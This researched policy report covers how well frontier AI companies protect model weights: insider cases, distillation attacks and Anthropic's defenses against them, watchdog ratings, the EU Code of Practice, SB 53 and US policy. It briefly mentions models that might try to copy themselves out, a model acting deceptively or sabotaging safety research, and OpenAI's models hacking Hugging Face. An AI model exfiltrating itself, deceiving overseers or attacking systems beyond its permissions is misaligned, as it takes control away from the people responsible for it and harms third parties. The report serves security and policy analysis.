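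In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied trade secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Public accounts of the lawsuit mention confidential technical information but not weights. The lawsuit presents only xAI's allegations, so Ding's conviction is much firmer evidence that an insider can take a great deal from a company with an experienced security team. Neither case shows directly how well companies protect weights, because documents and code are smaller than weights and more employees need access to them.

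In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a key they had obtained to access Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was offering to only a few partners. They had access for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said they had accessed no weights or customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the unauthorized use began on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

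Unauthorized use of a model is far less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can cancel an access key but cannot recall a copied file. The incident does test detection, however. Anthropic reacted quickly once it knew, but the contractors had already had access for about two weeks. A thief with an equally quiet route to the weights could have copied a multi-terabyte model in that time, unless the limits on outgoing data were strict.

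### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

The public cases closest to weight theft are leaks by people outside the company. Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the company's older models. Both companies had given outsiders a copy, so the leaks are weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a frontier company's own storage.

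A company might never notice that a state had copied its model, because copying leaves the original in place and the state would have every reason to use the copy secretly. If the company did notice, it might keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the 2023 intrusion. Theft by a criminal group would be more likely to come to light, because the group would probably demand a ransom, sell the model or publish it.

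The public record gives some reassurance that criminals haven't stolen a company's weights, but almost none about states, because thefts by states are less likely to become public. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 20 percent chance that a state had stolen the weights, and one in ten such thefts became public. Hearing of no theft would lower that chance only to about 18 percent. If the chance of a theft by criminals was also 20 percent, but nine in ten such thefts became public, hearing of none would lower it to about 2 percent.

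### Distillation is a separate problem

News reports about China "stealing" American AI often concern distillation, which requires only a model's answers, not its weights. The warning about distillation that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in September 2026 is not evidence that anyone has taken weights. A distiller still needs a base model and computing power, and the resulting imitation usually lacks some of the original's abilities. Better protection for the weights would not stop distillation, because distillers collect answers through the same service as ordinary customers.

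In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks involving more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's August Risk Report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in risky abilities such as hacking. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, involved about 150,000 exchanges, fifteen times the report's transcript threshold, but that number alone does not show how much DeepSeek's models improved.

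Anthropic now gives users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of what they write between steps of a task. To test these defenses, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models learned less about coding and hacking than from earlier transcripts, but results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

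If defenses against distillation improve, some distillers may try to steal model weights instead, as Anthropic expects. That seems most likely for companies that want a competitive model cheaply and have a government willing to help them. An intelligence service that wants the best model without its safeguards already has reason to try to steal the weights, because even successful distillation would give it only an imitation.

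## Who checks the promises: watchdog ratings, law and the US government

Outside checks on AI companies mostly examine what the companies write about their security rather than the security itself. Watchdog groups grade published documents. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework but lets the company decide what to promise. The European Union has stronger powers and receives reports that the public may never see, but it dropped a plan to require SL3. The US government is probably best placed to test defenses against foreign spies, but it offers mostly voluntary help in its published policies.

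### Watchdog ratings

Stein-Perlman (2025) built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that lists actions companies can take to make AI safer and collects public information on what they are doing. One item, which is close to SL5, measures whether a company is preparing to protect its weights and code from the top-priority operations of the most capable states by the time AI massively speeds up AI research. When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, Google DeepMind had 5 percent on this item, Anthropic had 3 percent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek had zero.

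The item measures preparation for a future danger, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought them better than any existing substitute. In an online discussion, he shared the impression that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic, but said it was hard to capture this with objective criteria based on public information. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from the two-point gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

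SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches risk management, rates the companies' published frameworks. It looks at how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) borrows these criteria for one of its six categories but leaves the grading to its own panel. For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall grades were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. The scores most relevant to security promises were:

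| Company | Preparing to stop top state attackers (AI Lab Watch, September 2025) | Safety frameworks (index, July 2026) | Information sharing (index, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 0% | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | C | B- |
| Meta | 0% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | D | D |

The index has no separate grade for the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared a grading sheet that set each company's framework beside the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice, so reviewers using it were comparing one document with another.

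The five companies rank in almost the same order on frameworks as on information sharing. Perhaps careful companies also publish more, or perhaps reviewers can give credit only for what they see. A company with strong security that publishes nothing could score below one with weak security and a polished framework. But openness also exposes a company to criticism. The index urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from promises to pause, and a company can avoid that criticism by never making such a promise.

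Ratings are more useful for checking whether promises last, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

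Companies can add to the public evidence by answering the index's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so this time, while xAI failed to for the first time. A poor grade carries no legal penalty, so its effect depends on whether customers, investors or employees care.

The Midas Project, another watchdog group, compares companies' conduct with their commitments. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. Outsiders can confirm a missed deadline much more easily than a missing control on a company's internal network. The group's most serious complaint, against OpenAI, relies on California law.

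### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. The March 2025 draft, which appears in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, would have committed signatories to a RAND level. The final text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not:

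| | Draft of March 2025 | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | SL3 or equivalent | None |
| Attackers to plan for | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, including AI systems | A list the company writes, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects |
| State attackers | Research and implement SL4 measures if the company foresees OC4 attackers | No specific rule |
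| What to protect | Weights, training methods, training data and code | Models and physical infrastructure, with detailed measures mainly for unreleased weights |

The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance companies can cite when explaining their measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had written a sample framework based on the draft. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* required SL3 before a company developed a model that could help novices make biological weapons, and at least SL4 before it developed one that could automate much of AI research. It warned that the SL4 measures "have not yet been developed." This is a reasonable objection to making SL4 a legal minimum, but it doesn't apply to SL3. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic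 at or just below SL3, so the draft would have set a minimum that they could probably meet with some extra work.

The final Code still requires a signatory to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt those weights in storage and transit, and set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. The signatory must also check the backgrounds of people who might gain access, and isolate models that could try to copy themselves out. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt if it is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from it.

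The Code's wording on attackers leaves companies more discretion. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to target its models should include them in its list of attackers, and the leading companies openly expect this. But under the Code, security need only be enough to make the risk "acceptable," and the company is the first to judge what that means. The Code also includes insider threats without exception, which fits poorly with Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders." Anthropic could reply that the Code doesn't specify which insiders a company must be able to stop, and that Anthropic's own standard covers the rest of its employees.

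The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the three Chinese companies in the index is on the list. According to Euronews (2025), Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," but must still comply with the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

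The AI Office gets information that the watchdogs don't. A signatory must give the Office a report on a model's risks and security by the time it puts the model on the market, and can redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models. The Office can therefore ask about the kind of caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August Risk Report.

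But companies write these reports themselves, and the Code calls for independent security reviews only if a company's internal expertise is inadequate. Checking the claims takes skilled staff, and the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The Code's security duties apply during development, but the report is due only when a model goes on sale, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for some time before the Office receives a report on it.

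### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Each must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum security level. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

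Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but as passed in 2025, the law counts a theft of model weights as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly, the company would probably not have to report the theft, even if it knew about it. The law therefore does little to inform the public about such thefts.

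The Midas Project's complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described the model as the company's first launch with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a High-risk model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The complaint shows how a dispute over a security promise might go, although it did not concern weight security.

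OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods. It said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this model could not. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

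The dispute supports a common criticism that laws like SB 53 reward vague promises. It is much harder for a regulator to show that a company lacked "appropriate controls" than that it missed a deadline for reaching SL3. OpenAI's defense relied partly on unclear wording it had written itself. Anthropic also fits the criticism, because it withdrew its requirement for security that could withstand state attackers less than two months after the law took effect. But it gave other reasons for doing so, and it had already replaced detailed controls with general aims in 2024.

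Companies also have reasons to avoid vague promises. The law bans misleading statements about compliance, companies must publicly explain changes to their frameworks, and reviewers for the index mark down frameworks whose thresholds nobody can measure. These pressures are probably weaker than the risk of a fine. Even so, SB 53 improves on a purely voluntary system, because a company that leaves a specific promise on its website now has a legal reason to honor it. Setting a minimum for what frameworks must promise would be a better remedy for vagueness. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly said the law sets a low floor: companies choose their own plan, can change it, and must not violate it or lie about it.

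OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune that this stance might partly serve to hinder competitors and could help OpenAI's image after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI may well have had such motives, but a rule that benefits a large company can still make its weights harder to steal.

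### What the US government offers and requires

The last two US administrations have treated the theft of AI as a national security problem that companies need help with. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden made collecting intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority and told agencies to share relevant cybersecurity and counterintelligence information with developers. He also arranged voluntary testing of new models, with the NSA and the Department of Energy contributing classified expertise on hacking and nuclear weapons. This testing measures what a model could help someone do, not whether a spy could steal it.

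President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored lighter regulation but made a similar offer. It directed defense, intelligence and other agencies to work with leading developers on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for security standards that would help data centers serving the military and intelligence agencies resist attacks by the most capable states. Neither document required companies that sell AI to the public to meet a particular level of weight security.

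An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government can therefore quickly compel a company to act when it considers a model dangerous. But suspending a model would not stop a foreign intelligence service that already had a copy of the weights from using it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers security against theft.

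### The argument over mandatory security

Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that voluntary help is not enough. He compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities, which no government would leave to defend themselves against foreign states. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For medium-risk models, he would require transparency and safety tests, along with state-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centers, staff with security clearances and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. The government would share the cost.

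Arnold's case relies heavily on Gladstone AI's April 2025 report, which said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. He also says that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important AI secrets, including model weights. That may be true, but no public evidence establishes it. The case for stronger rules doesn't depend on it, because if secure data centers take years to build and the most dangerous models are only months away, waiting for proof of a theft would mean starting too late.

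Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have good reasons to protect their technology from China, and that American strength depends on letting them move quickly while export controls slow their rivals. As a compromise, Amodei has proposed a federal rule that would require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans but let them choose their methods. Arnold considers this useful but insufficient, because disclosure does not prevent espionage.

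Arnold is right about disclosure. The opponents' point about incentives is weakest for theft by states, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The opponents' concern about burdens is more serious. Strict rules would cost small developers more relative to their size, and a detailed list of controls could become outdated. Companies also complained that the specific measures in earlier drafts of the EU Code were too prescriptive. The March 2025 draft instead required a level of protection, which avoids some of these problems, but then someone has to test whether the company has reached that level.

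Secrecy is the other difficulty. If the government classified the most capable models and the methods for building them, watchdogs and journalists would know even less than they do now, and the public would have to trust officials as well as companies. Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he still favors secrecy for high-risk models and the most sensitive parts of middle-tier models.

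Congress has considered a smaller step. The bipartisan Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold supports, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook on threats to advanced AI and ways to defend against them. The playbook would give companies some of the government's expertise, but would not by itself require them to follow it.
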